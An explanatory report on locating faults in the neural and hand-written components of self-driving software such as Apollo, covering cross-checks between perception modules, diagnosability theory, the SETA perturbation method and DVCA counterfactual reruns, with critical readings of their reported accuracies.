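# Fault localisation in the neural perception and control components of self-driving cars

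## What a fault is in a self-driving system, and how locating it is scored

Fault localisation is the step in debugging where developers find where a defect lies, after a test or an accident has shown that one exists, so that they can correct it. In a self-driving car, the defect may be in ordinary program code, a configuration setting, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) or the data used to train it. The car's behaviour on the road seldom reveals which. Much of the published research runs driving software in a simulator, and that software is very often Apollo, an open-source platform from the Chinese company Baidu.

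### Modular and end-to-end designs

The dominant design for more than two decades was a pipeline of separate modules, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of nearby objects, lane markings and traffic lights. Positioning estimates where the car is. Engineers usually call this module "localisation", which is easily confused with fault localisation. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users, planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The modules exchange messages, and each message is one output from one module. In Apollo, a module usually runs at least ten times a second, and some run a hundred times, according to *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues,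 2024).

Perception and prediction depend on neural networks more than the other components do. *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) lists separate networks in Apollo 9.0 for detecting objects in camera images, detecting objects in lidar data, finding traffic lights and tracing lanes, and several more for forecasting trajectories. It describes an older style of planning, in which a program lays a lattice of possible states over the road ahead and searches it for the best-scoring path. Positioning typically combines satellite and inertial readings by a fixed mathematical rule, and control is usually hand-written as well.

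A single module can also mix learned and hand-written parts. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), Peng and colleagues examined 28 networks in Apollo and found that some feed their outputs to others, while hand-written code filters out invalid outputs and fills gaps. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues count more than 29,000 lines of code in Apollo's prediction module alone and describe a real bug there. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake, because the prediction module had forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in a hand-written filter, not in the networks. The filter's condition was too broad, so it threw out valid candidate paths, and later steps then picked a wrong one from what remained. A bug in a module that contains networks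 is thus not necessarily a bug in a network, and a test of a localisation method on "prediction faults" may involve no learned component.

An end-to-end network replaces the pipeline with one system that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or controls. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace its appeal to weaknesses in how the modular design connects its parts. Developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little bearing on planning, and the planner may receive information late or in a simplified form that omits details the sensors recorded. The earliest end-to-end systems mapped a camera image straight to a steering command. Most current ones keep some internal structure, such as a map of the scene from above or a set of detected objects.

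Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a hybrid. The company trains its model end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Waymo's commercial fleet uses this design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Developers can inspect the explicit objects after a failure, but these may not reveal the fault. The parts of the model also pass one another embeddings, long lists of learned numbers with no fixed human meaning, and an embedding can be misleading even when the object list is correct.

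### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never become failures. In a self-driving car, the fault is the defect that needs correcting, the error is a wrong output from a module or network, and the failure is wrong behaviour by the whole vehicle, such as a collision or an unfinished route.

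Papers on self-driving cars do not use "fault" consistently in this sense. Because real bugs are scarce, Wan and colleagues built a second test set by altering messages, for example by deleting a detected object or giving it the wrong speed. They call these changes "injected faults", but in the vocabulary above they are errors, because no defective code or weights caused them. A method that finds the altered message has found where things first went wrong, but not what to correct. Zheng and colleagues instead planted defects in the code itself. Both kinds of change are called injected faults, so readers need to know exactly what the researchers planted to interpret an accuracy figure.

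A fault can be far removed from the failure it causes. In a hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a city street at dusk, and a self-driving car hits her without braking. Any one of the faults in the table would be enough to cause this.

| Where the fault lies | The fault | First wrong message |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Annotators left half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled, and the detector learned to ignore them | Perception: no pedestrian |
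| Weights of the detector | The labels were right, but the network responds too weakly to dark clothing | Perception: no pedestrian |
| Parameter in perception | The network detects her, but an over-strict confidence threshold discards the detection | Perception: no pedestrian |
| Weights of the predictor | The network forecasts that she will wait at the kerb | Prediction: a pedestrian standing still |
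| Code in positioning | A map-matching bug places the car one lane too far left | Positioning: wrong lane |
| Parameter in planning | The minimum clearance from pedestrians is too small | Planning: a path past her at full speed |
| Code in control | A bug drops strong braking requests | Control: no brake command |

Bad labels, weak weights and an overly strict threshold all produce the same wrong perception message. Even a search that located that message perfectly would leave the developer with three possible faults, each needing a different repair. Labels and weights are also not fully separate locations, because wrong labels cause errors through the weights learned from them. A developer could correct the labels and retrain, or change the weights directly.

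### The levels of localisation

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out to find all research on debugging these systems and to give it common definitions. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, for papers from January 2015 to February 2025 that combined a term for self-driving with a term for debugging. The search returned 6,641 papers. They screened the 2,000 that the index ranked as most relevant, which they thought was enough because the ten papers they started from all ranked in the first 1,300. Screening by title left 117 papers, and they eventually kept 15, two of which study records of past bugs and propose no method. The total is small partly because the criteria were strict and excluded work on testing and on explaining a model's decisions in general. It still suggests that debugging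 has had little attention compared with testing, on which they cite many surveys.

Their scheme divides debugging into four tasks. Simplification looks for the smallest set of surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and other entities that still produces the failure. Explanation describes in readable form why the failure happened, and repair changes the system so that it no longer happens. For localisation, they treat the driving system as a set of elements *C* with an observed failure *f*, and look for a minimal subset *C′* of *C* such that *f* occurs only while the elements of *C′* are in place. This definition is hard to apply literally, because a car without its planning module does not drive at all. Researchers may instead replace the suspect output with a correct one and repeat the drive, which is called a counterfactual rerun.

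The elements may be large or small. At module level the answer is "perception" or "planning", which is useful in a company where separate teams build the modules. At message level it is one output at one moment. Wan and colleagues consider this especially useful for learned components, because the input that led to a wrong message can be paired with the right output and used as new training data. At code level the answer is a function, a line or a parameter. *ROCAS* (2024), a study of simulated accidents, attributes one Apollo collision to the planning setting `yield_distance`. Planning has 222 such settings, about a fifth of Apollo's total, so knowing only the module would still leave many settings to check. The study attributes another collision to perception, but its results table lists no setting for it.

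Shaw and colleagues' taxonomy goes no deeper than the code. They mention methods that search a network for faulty neurons or weights, but leave them out as general machine-learning techniques. They also exclude end-to-end systems, arguing that these are black boxes debugged much like any other neural network and that most existing debugging techniques need access to internal modules. This scope fits the 15 papers, but it is harder to defend for the subject as a whole because it leaves out the design that carmakers are now adopting. It also leaves out the neuron or weight and the training example, two levels at which a developer would have to correct a learned component.

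### Why the search is harder than in ordinary software

In ordinary software, a developer often has hundreds of small tests and a record of which lines each one executed. Spectrum-based fault localisation uses these records to give every line a suspiciousness score, which is high for lines that run mainly in failing tests. The basic method fails on driving software because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, most modules run in every drive, so passed and failed drives cover much the same code. The program also usually keeps running when the car crashes, so there is usually no error message to show where the fault is.

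The oracle, the rule that decides whether a drive was correct, returns a single pass or fail for the whole drive. Wan and colleagues estimate that a simulated test lasts one to two minutes, in which each module runs 600 to 1,200 times at ten runs a second, and that one planning message can contain more than a thousand numbers. Applying a fail verdict to every message would label hundreds of correct outputs as wrong. The alternative, an oracle for each module's output, is largely an unsolved problem. Manual inspection is slow. Experienced researchers in the same group commonly needed half a day or a full day to understand one recording, even with a good visualisation tool.

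Errors also spread from one module to the next. In the overtaking case from Apollo, the visible misbehaviour was a cautious plan, but that plan was reasonable given the false forecast. When Zheng and colleagues tested their own method, its few wrong answers mostly named a module next to the faulty one. Other errors disappear before they affect the driving. A detector may miss a distant car for a few frames without any effect, because object tracking fills the gap. A wrong message that precedes a collision therefore may not have caused it. The closed loop makes the fault even harder to locate, because every steering or braking command changes what the sensors record next, and one early error can make all later messages differ from those of a correct drive.

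Repeating a drive is an unreliable way to test a suspected fault, because runs of the same scenario can differ. Wan and colleagues found that the car's position and the timing of its planning messages differed between two runs of an identical scenario, so a message from one run had no exact counterpart in the other. Experiments in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) showed significant variation in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, under the same starting conditions and history of events. About a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may pass on one run and fail on another, according to a study cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds that results can also differ between simulators. A failure that disappears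 after a change may therefore have disappeared by chance, which is why Zheng and colleagues ran each of their test cases at least three times.

### How researchers score a method

Module accuracy is the share of cases in which a method names the module that contains the fault. It assumes that only one module is faulty in each case. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that two independent faults will hardly ever occur together, given that Waymo's cars have driven up to 18,000 miles between human interventions. The argument does not cover faults that depend on each other, such as a weak detector and a planner with no margin for missed detections.

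Many methods return a ranked list. Top-*k* accuracy, or Acc@*k*, is the share of cases in which the true fault stands among the first *k* candidates:

Acc@*k* = (number of cases with the true fault at rank *k* or better) / (number of cases)

Top-k accuracy means little without the length of the full list. A random ordering of five modules achieves a top-3 accuracy of 60%, whereas five random guesses among thousands of functions would almost never include the faulty one. The size of each candidate also matters. Zheng and colleagues rank classes and functions rather than single lines, because faults in driving logic often spread over several related conditions and calls. An earlier bug study, cited by Shaw and colleagues, found that repairs to driving software change 104 lines on average, so there may be no single faulty line to locate.

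Some searches have many right answers, such as all the mislabelled images in a training set. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the method flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If a training set has 8 mislabelled images and a method flags 10 images, 4 of which are mislabelled, its precision is 0.40, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.44.

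Every module accuracy needs to be compared with that of the simplest baseline, which always names the most common module. This baseline scores well on collections of real bugs because most of those bugs are in planning. Seven of the eight real bugs that Wan and colleagues assembled are in planning, so the baseline would score 87.5%, one bug short of a perfect score. Its recall for perception, where the eighth bug lies, would be zero. Five of the nine real bugs in Zheng and colleagues' set are in planning, so the baseline scores 55.6% there, and each bug changes the score by 11.1 percentage points.

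Planting faults lets researchers spread them more evenly across modules. Zheng and colleagues planted 25 in planning, 19 each in control and prediction, and none in perception, which lowers the accuracy of always guessing the most common module to 39.7%. The faults were defects such as inverted conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. Success on the 19 prediction cases is therefore evidence that a method can find bad code in a module that also contains networks, but not that it can find faults in the networks' weights or training data.

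## Checking modules against one another: what can be identified in principle

Model-based diagnosis is a method for finding the faulty part of a system from inconsistent observations. In de Kleer and Williams's 1987 version, a model predicts each component's correct output, and a search looks for the smallest set of failing components that would explain the wrong measurements. Such predictions are rarely possible for perception, because they would require knowing in advance what was on the road. But many perception outputs must agree with one another. A camera detector and a lidar detector covering the same stretch of road should report the same objects. If a detector labels an object a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, it should still label it a cyclist, with more than 60% confidence, in the next five frames.

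Developers can write such requirements as automatic checks and infer from the failures which module is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) develops this idea in detail for self-driving cars. Its method runs while the car drives and needs no record of what was actually around the car, unlike a rerun in which researchers replace a module's output with the correct output.

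### Two detectors and three

Suppose the lidar detector reports a pedestrian at the kerb and the camera detector does not. The check between them fails, so at least one is wrong. But the check would fail in the same way whether the camera detector had missed a real pedestrian or the lidar detector had reported one who was not there, so repeating it will not tell the developers which detector is wrong.

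A radar detector covering the same area adds two more checks. Each single error now leaves its own pattern:

| Wrong output | Camera–lidar check | Camera–radar check | Lidar–radar check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, both missing the pedestrian | Pass | Fail | Fail |

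The last two rows are identical. If at most one detector is wrong, we can correctly conclude from this pattern that it is the radar detector. But if the camera and lidar detectors have both missed the pedestrian, by the same reasoning we would wrongly fault the radar detector, the only one that detected her. The list of outcomes is called a syndrome, and we can be certain which detectors are wrong only if no two possible sets of errors produce the same syndrome.

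### How many errors the checks can identify

Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this problem in 1967 for groups of computer processors that test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied their theory to perception. In the theory, a correct module always reaches the right verdict on a module it checks, while a wrong module may return any verdict. A system of *n* modules is *t*-diagnosable if its syndrome always identifies every wrong module, provided that no more than *t* are wrong at once. This is true exactly when three conditions hold:

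- *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1.
- At least *t* other modules check each module.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, every group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules checks more than *p* modules outside the group.

The correct modules must therefore outnumber the wrong ones. If a module has fewer than *t* checkers, all of them could be wrong at once, leaving no reliable check on that module. The condition on groups excludes systems in which most checks are within one cluster.

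A ring of five modules, each checking the next, meets the first condition for identifying two errors, but it has too few checks. Only module 1 checks module 2. If both are wrong, the syndrome can be the same as when module 1 alone is wrong, so the ring is only 1-diagnosable.

The same thing happens in the 2020 paper's more realistic example, a positioning system with eleven modules that process satellite, lidar, camera and inertial data and a detailed map. For example, the map module can reject a satellite position that lies in water, and the module that estimates motion from camera images can reject an underexposed image. Eleven modules would be enough to identify five simultaneous errors if only the number of modules mattered. But one module has only two checkers, and one group of eight modules checks just a single module outside the group, so the guarantee covers only one wrong module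 at a time. Adding sensors improves the guarantee only if developers also add checks that connect them to the rest of the system.

Checks across time can help. In another example from the paper, three modules form a 1-diagnosable system at each instant, and linking three consecutive instants, 10 milliseconds apart, makes the combined system 3-diagnosable. Each module counts separately at each instant, so one module that is wrong at all three instants accounts for all three errors that can be identified. Checks across time therefore help mainly with brief errors that happen to coincide, whereas a network that cannot recognise some kind of object tends to produce long-lasting errors.

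### The diagnostic graph

The 2022 paper extends the theory to unreliable checks and to several kinds of error per module. It represents the system as a diagnostic graph whose nodes stand for failure modes and relations. A failure mode is a specific thing that can go wrong with a module or its output, such as a missed obstacle, and is either active or inactive. Each relation connects to the failure modes it constrains. Some relations come from test outcomes, and others come from prior knowledge, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

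Antonante and colleagues use "fault" for any active failure mode, including a network that runs as programmed but gives a wrong answer. This report's term for that is "error", so the graph can locate an error in the camera detector but not the defect that needs correcting.

The paper defines three deterministic models of a test, which differ in how far developers can trust its outcome:

| Test model | No failure mode active | Some active, but not all | All active |
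|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

Weak-OR allows for two classifiers that give the same wrong label and so appear to agree. None of the three models allows false alarms, so the paper adds a probabilistic model called Noisy-OR:

P(pass) = ∏ᵢ (1 − *d*ᵢ)^*f*ᵢ × (1 − *a*ᵢ)^(1 − *f*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if failure mode *i* is active and 0 otherwise, *d*ᵢ is the probability that the test detects it, and *a*ᵢ is the probability of a false alarm for it. A test of two outputs with *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.05 for each passes about 90% of the time when both outputs are right, 9.5% when one is wrong and 1% when both are wrong.

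Three kinds of algorithm then infer the failure modes from the syndrome. The deterministic one uses integer programming to find the smallest set of active failure modes that satisfies every relation. Suppose a fusion module merges the camera and lidar detections, and the camera output disagrees with both the lidar output and the merged output. Five combinations of failing modules would explain this, but only one involves a single module, the camera detector.

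The smallest explanation for a disagreement can be wrong when errors spread between modules. If the lidar detector reports an obstacle that does not exist and the fusion module accepts it, the correct camera output will disagree with both. The smallest explanation is then a single fault in the camera detector, because the algorithm counts the wrong lidar and fusion outputs as two separate failures unless a relation in the graph links them.

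The probabilistic algorithm turns the diagnostic graph into a factor graph, which represents a joint probability as a product of smaller terms. It multiplies the terms for all the relations and searches for the most probable combination of failure modes. Unlike the deterministic algorithm, it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. It needs labelled drives to learn how reliable each test is, and its search is approximate because an exact one can take too long on large graphs. The third approach trains a graph neural network, in which connected nodes repeatedly exchange lists of numbers, to label each failure mode directly as active or inactive.

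### Experiments with Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tested these algorithms on Apollo 7's obstacle detection system in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. Its four modules were a neural camera detector, a neural lidar detector, a radar detector, and a module that fused their results. Each module's output could have three failure modes: a missed or falsely reported obstacle, a position error above 2.5 metres, and a wrong class. Comparing all six pairs of outputs for each failure mode gave 18 tests.

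The experiments used ten scenarios designed to be hard for perception, including a hidden pedestrian, two turkeys on the road and an overturned truck modelled on a Tesla crash in Taiwan, with varied times of day and weather. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 snapshots, of which 1,320 were used for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final test. The simulator supplied the true positions and classes of the obstacles.

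The errors arose when Apollo's own modules, including two trained networks, processed difficult scenes, rather than being planted by the researchers. This makes it one of the more direct tests on learned components. Some errors may still come from the simulator, since Apollo's camera network had learned from real images and here received rendered ones.

The table gives percentage accuracy for the single-instant graphs. One baseline marks everything involved in a failed test as faulty. The other marks only the less reliable module, according to a fixed ranking. From most to least reliable, the ranking is radar, fusion, lidar and camera.

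| Method | Identifying wrong outputs | Identifying failing modules | Detecting that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 |
| Best graph neural network | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 |
| Deterministic | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 |
| Baseline: fixed ranking | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 |
| Baseline: blame everything | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 |

The factor graph was best at identifying which outputs were wrong but much worse than the baselines at detecting that something was wrong. A baseline raises an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph sometimes treats the failed test as a false alarm. This helps it avoid flagging correct outputs as wrong but also makes it miss some real errors. A baseline may therefore be better for a car that only uses fault detection to decide when to slow down.

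The accuracies for outputs are high partly because most failure modes were inactive most of the time. The test set contained 1,980 output labels, 12 for each of the 165 snapshots. The factor graph's precision of 85.22% and recall of 67.12% imply that it found 98 of 146 active failure modes and raised 17 false alarms. A monitor that never reported a failure would have got 92.6% of the output labels right, and at least 77.9% of the module labels, about five points below the factor graph's accuracy for modules.

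The module column matters most for locating a fault, and in that column the fixed ranking beat every more elaborate method. The ranking contains the designers' judgement about which sensors to trust, so it is wrong whenever the less trusted sensor is right. The labels are also a poor guide to where an error began, because the researchers counted a module as failing whenever its output was wrong, even if it was a fusion module passing on a lidar error. The experiment therefore measured how well the methods found modules with wrong outputs, which are not always the source of the error.

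The theoretical guarantees also do not carry over to the deterministic results, because the paper assumes Weaker-OR tests for its deterministic algorithm. The graph could identify any five active failure modes if the 18 tests behaved as OR tests, and any three if they behaved as Weak-OR tests. The number falls to zero with Weaker-OR tests, which the paper calls the easiest to implement in practice.

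They also derived a statistical bound that applies to all the algorithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of wrongly labelled failure modes per snapshot is at most

average on the sample + *N* √(ln(2/δ) / (2*W*))

where *N* is the number of failure modes and *W* the number of snapshots. With 16 failure modes, 165 snapshots and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 1.7 mistakes. The bound assumes that the snapshots are independent and come from the same conditions the car will meet later. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart in one drive are not independent, and a new city may not resemble ten scripted scenarios.

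Linking pairs of consecutive snapshots changed accuracy little. The factor graph's accuracy across outputs and modules combined rose from 93.30% to 93.60%, while the deterministic algorithm's fell from 91.06% to 89.26%. The factor graph needed about 0.8 milliseconds per single snapshot, so speed was not an obstacle.

### When redundant networks fail together

Another scenario, held out of the training data, shows both the value of comparing sensors and its main weakness. A deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera network did not, so the check between them failed and the monitor correctly identified the camera detector as faulty. The alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

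As the car drew closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar network missed it as well. The camera and lidar outputs now both showed a clear road, so every check passed, and for a few metres the monitor reported no failure. The alarm returned only when the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take earlier detections into account, since an object that has just left one sensor's view has probably not vanished. That would have helped here, but it would not help with an animal that no detector had ever reported.

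Redundancy protects against independent errors. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If they always miss the same pedestrians, both miss one in 100, and comparing their outputs reveals none of these errors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* notes that classifiers trained on similar data can give the same wrong label. Camera and lidar networks use different sensors, but they can still miss the same objects if neither training set contains many deer, or if the same annotators left half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled in both.

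Noisy-OR handles this case badly. Its formula makes a test more likely to fail when a second failure mode is active, provided that the test detects errors more often than it raises false alarms. In the numerical example above, the chance of a pass fell from 9.5% to 1% when both outputs were wrong. But if two networks miss the same deer, the test is certain to pass, because it only compares the number of obstacles. Weak-OR allows for such a pass, but its guarantee still requires a limit on how many failure modes are active at once. Neither model measures how often two particular networks fail on the same input. Developers would have to estimate that from labelled data.

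Later work by the group depends on a similar assumption. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, asked which perception errors justify an emergency manoeuvre. They start from an error that a monitor has already identified and construct plausible alternative scenes, for example one with an obstacle that only the radar reported. A prediction network then forecasts how road users will move in each scene. The risk is the probability that the planned path is dangerous in the alternative scene, given that it looks safe in the scene the car perceived.

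On 100 perception-failure scenarios built in nuPlan, a driving simulation platform, the method's F1 score was twice that of the best baseline. The score measures how well the method recognises dangerous errors, not how well it locates them, because the method takes the identification as given. The procedure for building alternative scenes assumes that at least one module is correct. While both networks were missing the deer and the radar could not detect it, no alternative scene built from the current detections would have included the deer.

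### Perturbing the input: SETA

Developers can compare a module's output with its own earlier output instead of with another module's. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) alters an input in a way that should leave the output unchanged, such as adding fog to an image, and checks whether each module still gives the same answer. A requirement of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. Checking it requires neither a second sensor nor a known correct answer. The relation can be tailored to a module's task, as can the rules that some other methods apply to recordings.

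A run counts as failed if any module breaks one of its relations. SETA then calculates a failure contribution *FC* for each module *i* and converts it into a share *α* of the total:

*FC*ᵢ = (failed runs in which module *i* breaks a relation) / (all failed runs)

*α*ᵢ = *FC*ᵢ / Σⱼ *FC*ⱼ

If a detector breaks its relations in 80 of 100 failed runs and a classifier does so in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are two thirds and one third. A run counts as "failed" here if some output changed too much, even if the vehicle did nothing wrong.

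The main test used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles rather than cars. A small neural detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and passes some of them to one of five classifiers, which read details such as the speed limit. Chowdhury and D'Souza applied simulated weather, blur and noise to images from a public set of railway scenes. After each change, the detector had to report no new objects, keep the remaining boxes almost in place and leave their labels unchanged. Each classifier had to return the same label as before.

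The detector received the highest score under every type of corruption, with 0.50 for changed brightness, 0.45 for fog and 0.07 for impulse noise. The speed-sign classifier scored 0.35, 0.30 and 0.02 on the same three. The formula requires the scores of all modules to add up to 1 for each type of corruption. With the signal classifier included, they add up to 1.05 for brightness and only 0.10 for impulse noise, so they cannot be the shares that the formula defines. The scores may still show which corruptions affect which module, but they do not reliably divide the blame between modules. The railway test also gives no measure of localisation accuracy, because the researchers planted no faults and did not otherwise know which module was at fault.

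The rules can even assign blame to the wrong module. The detector's relations forbid new objects but allow old ones to disappear, so a detector that loses a speed sign in fog violates none of them. The speed-sign classifier then receives no image and does not run. In any failed run, the published algorithm adds a violation to every module that ran on only one of the two versions of the image, so it would blame the classifier for the detector's miss.

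In a separate test on three image classifiers working side by side, Chowdhury and D'Souza could compare their results with known accuracies. SETA's estimates were within two percentage points of the true values, but it ranked the wrong classifier as the weakest. It estimated 81.33% for a small custom network, whose true accuracy was 80.00%, and 81.74% for VGG16, a standard network, whose true accuracy was 79.84%. The two true accuracies differ by only 0.16 points, too little for the mistake to count heavily against the method. The classifiers also did not feed one another, so the test could not show whether SETA can trace an error through a pipeline. A further test, on text recognition, measured how stable the output was but did not attribute errors to individual modules.

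The SETA paper describes the scores as correlations, not causes, and notes that people must write the relations by hand. A more fundamental problem is that a module can be consistent but wrong. If a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in the original image and in every altered version, it satisfies all its relations, and SETA would give it a perfect score on those images. Conflicting radar data might expose the error.

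## Rerunning a simulated crash with one module corrected

A simulator places every vehicle and pedestrian itself, so it provides the independent reference that comparisons between modules lack. Developers can use this reference to rerun a crash with one module's output corrected. If the car no longer crashes, that module's errors helped to cause the crash.

Rerunning a crash with one module corrected follows a counterfactual account of causation, in which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Wan and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called driving violation cause analysis (DVCA), which they motivate with the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Their test, *dtest*(*S*), repeats a failed drive with every message in the set *S* corrected and returns pass or fail. Failures include collisions, speeding and not reaching the destination. With nothing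 corrected, the car fails as before, so *dtest*(∅) = fail. A module qualifies as the cause only if correcting all of its messages changes the result to a pass.

### DVCA: replacing outputs with the simulator's truth

DVCA replaces each suspect message with an ideal output, since the next module still needs an input:

| Module | What replaces its output |
|---|---|
| Perception | The true position, size and speed of the surrounding objects |
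| Prediction | The paths that the scenario script makes other road users follow |
| Positioning | The car's true position |
| Control | The simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path |
| Planning | No substitute |

Planning has no substitute because no known algorithm always finds the best path in the time available. As Wan and colleagues point out, a developer who had a flawless planner would not need to debug one. DVCA therefore identifies planning by elimination:

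1. Correct all the other modules together. If the car still fails, planning is the cause.
2. Otherwise, correct perception, prediction, control and positioning one at a time, in that order. The first module whose correction prevents the failure is the cause.

Wan and colleagues describe the first step as correcting every module except planning, but their pseudocode does not correct perception. This may matter little when the error concerns another road user, because the substitute for the prediction module already supplies that road user's true path. But a misread traffic light would stay uncorrected, and DVCA would wrongly attribute the crash to planning.

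The order of tests within the second step matters for a similar reason. If a detector misses a pedestrian, correcting perception prevents the crash. Correcting prediction may prevent it too, because the ideal forecast includes her even though the detector missed her. Testing perception first keeps DVCA from attributing the detector's miss to prediction.

Once DVCA has identified a module other than planning, it searches for the decisive message, the last one where starting the correction still prevents the crash. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in all 600 messages of a drive. Correcting every message prevents the crash, but correcting only the last one does not. DVCA then corrects messages 300 to 600. If that prevents the crash, the decisive message is number 300 or later, and otherwise it is earlier. Repeated halving reduces the 600 candidates to one in about ten reruns.

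The result marks the last point at which the crash could have been avoided, and that point depends on the car's speed and brakes as well as on the detector. If the car needs 30 metres to stop, the decisive message comes from roughly 30 metres before the pedestrian, even if the detector started missing her at 80 metres. A developer collecting images for retraining would also want the images from those earlier misses. For planning, DVCA instead picks the first planned path that breaks a driving rule, because even a perfect planner may have no safe path left close to an obstacle.

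Messages from two runs of the same scenario do not line up exactly, so DVCA matches them by the state of the car. It rounds position, speed and acceleration to fixed units and treats messages with the same rounded values as equivalent. With a unit of 0.2 metres, a message sent at position (3, 1) matches one sent at (3.1, 1.05) if speed and acceleration also agree. Even with DVCA, Shaw and colleagues consider it difficult to link a failure to one module's output at one moment.

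Random variation can also lead DVCA to identify the wrong module. Suppose a crash recurs in only 90% of identical runs and the fault is in positioning, which DVCA tests last. Each of the three fault-free modules tested before it has a 10% chance of appearing to prevent the crash, so DVCA would identify one of them as faulty 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Requiring three crash-free runs in a row would cut this to about 0.3% but would take more simulation. Wan and colleagues suggest combining repeated runs in this way but leave it to future work.

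The substitutes are also better than any real module could be. The ideal forecast comes from the scenario script, so it includes a driver's sudden swerve before the driver has given any sign of it. If the car could have avoided the crash only by knowing about the swerve in advance, DVCA would attribute the crash to prediction, even though the prediction module may have no fault to correct. Perfect information also favours the planner, which passes the first step if it drives safely with that information, even if it leaves no margin for ordinary detection errors.

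### How much DVCA's accuracy shows

Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. To find real bugs, they searched for words such as "collision" in 9,711 merged pull requests, code changes that Apollo's developers had accepted. They managed to recreate six driving failures from these and added two that an earlier testing tool had found. DVCA identified the correct module and a correct message in all eight cases. It took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes for the seven planning bugs and 17.2 minutes for the perception bug, which required the message search.

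Always answering "planning" would score seven out of eight, so DVCA beats that strategy only on the perception bug. The paper's list gives only that bug's module and its symptom, a collision, which isn't enough to tell whether the defect was in a neural network or in the surrounding code.

The second test set is more varied. The researchers took five kinds of collision from US crash reports, such as hitting a pedestrian or a parked vehicle, and altered messages until Apollo's car crashed in the same way. They made 39 cases: 17 in perception, 11 in planning, 5 each in prediction and control, and 1 in positioning. DVCA identified the correct module in all 39, while always answering "perception" would have been right in 44% of them.

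For the 28 cases outside planning, though, the design of the test nearly guarantees a perfect score. The researchers had put the error into a module's output, and DVCA removes it by replacing that output with the correct one. If the car drove safely before they added the error, it should do so again. The test could still have exposed a badly built substitute or an interaction between modules, so a perfect score shows that the software works as intended, though not how well DVCA would handle a network that is slightly wrong about many things at once.

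The abstract reports message-level accuracy above 98%, but the figures in the paper's tables are slightly lower. DVCA found the right message in 38 of the 39 altered cases (97.4%), missing one control case. With the eight real bugs included, the total is 46 of 47 (97.9%). In the missed case, the reported message was less than a second away from an altered one. Wan and colleagues suspect that the rerun never reached some of the car states recorded in the original drive. The scoring is also lenient for long-lasting errors. Any message that results from the fault counts as right, so when a detector has failed for ten seconds, DVCA can report any message from those ten seconds and be scored as correct.

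They also report a "reduction rate", meant to show how much DVCA narrows the search:

reduction rate = 1 − 1/|*M*|

where |*M*| is the number of messages in the recorded drive. A recording with 100 messages gives 99% and one with 1,000 gives 99.9%. The formula depends only on the length of the recording, so any tool that names one message gets the same rate, whichever message it names. The researchers did enter zero for the control case that DVCA missed, which is why the average for control is 78.7% while the other modules all score above 98%. The useful information in the figure is therefore the message accuracy, which they report separately.

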